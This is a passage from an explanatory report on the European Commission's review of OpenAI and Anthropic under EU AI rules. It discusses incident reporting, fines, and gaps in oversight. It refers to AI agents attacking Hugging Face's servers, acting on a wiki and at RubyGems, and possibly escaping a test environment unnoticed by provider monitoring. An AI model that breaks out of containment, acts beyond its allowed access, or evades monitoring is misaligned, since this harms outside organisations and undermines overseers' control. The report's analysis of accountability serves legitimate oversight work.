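Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc repeated this on 6 December, and the Commission does not appear to have announced proceedings since. It has not found that either company broke the law.

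More than four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and Bloomberg's report, partly because the Commission could not make formal requests until 2 August. That date could also limit any fine. The attack on Hugging Face, the wiki incident and the RubyGems incident all happened before the Commission could impose fines, and EU law does not allow a penalty that was not in force at the time of the conduct. A fine would probably have to concern something that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an incident the company still had not reported. The Commission could also fine the company for a false answer to one of its requests.

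Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that fines are therefore its strongest power. His doubt about the usefulness of this power is still justified for models being tested, because a company cannot withdraw a model it never put on the market. To make a laboratory safer, the Commission would need to require the company to change how it runs its tests. The Commission can most easily justify such changes through the duties attached to the company's released models.

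### What the companies volunteered and what remains unknown

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their most serious known incidents before they had to answer formal questions. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its records and publishing what it found, since no victim appears to have publicly identified it first. These disclosures are evidence that self-reporting can work when a company knows about an incident and considers it serious.

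Providers often did not notice these incidents on their own. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers, and outside researchers found the agents on the wiki and at RubyGems. Anthropic discovered its three cases only after another company's announcement prompted it to look. There is no public sign that the provider's routine monitoring raised the first alarm in any of the four cases in the table. A provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and the deadlines in Commitment 9 do not begin until it notices.

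The other weak point is the companies' judgment of what is serious. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If "weeks" meant three, both the five-day and the 15-day deadlines would have expired before OpenAI publicly confirmed it. OpenAI has since introduced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster, and it disclosed further cases when it announced the framework on 16 September. Those disclosures came after outsiders had exposed two incidents, so they are weaker evidence of voluntary openness than the July announcements.

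In its October and November questions, the Commission also asked for the total number of incidents and a list of the affected EU organisations, which the voluntary documents apparently had not settled. An incident report should contain these basic facts, so the request suggests that the companies had reported individual cases without giving a complete account. They may also not have known the answers yet, because agents can leave traces on many websites and searching old logs takes time.

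The European DIGITAL SME Alliance observes that almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face and the evaluator METR have also published accounts. The Commission has not published OpenAI's incident report or the replies to its requests. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the reports were on time or whether the AI Office received the same account as the public.

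They also don't know what the companies had predicted. If OpenAI's Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol included a scenario in which agents escape from a test environment, the AI Office can compare the safeguards the report described with the ones that failed. If the report left that scenario out, the Commission can ask why, and OpenAI would have to defend an assessment it wrote before the attack.
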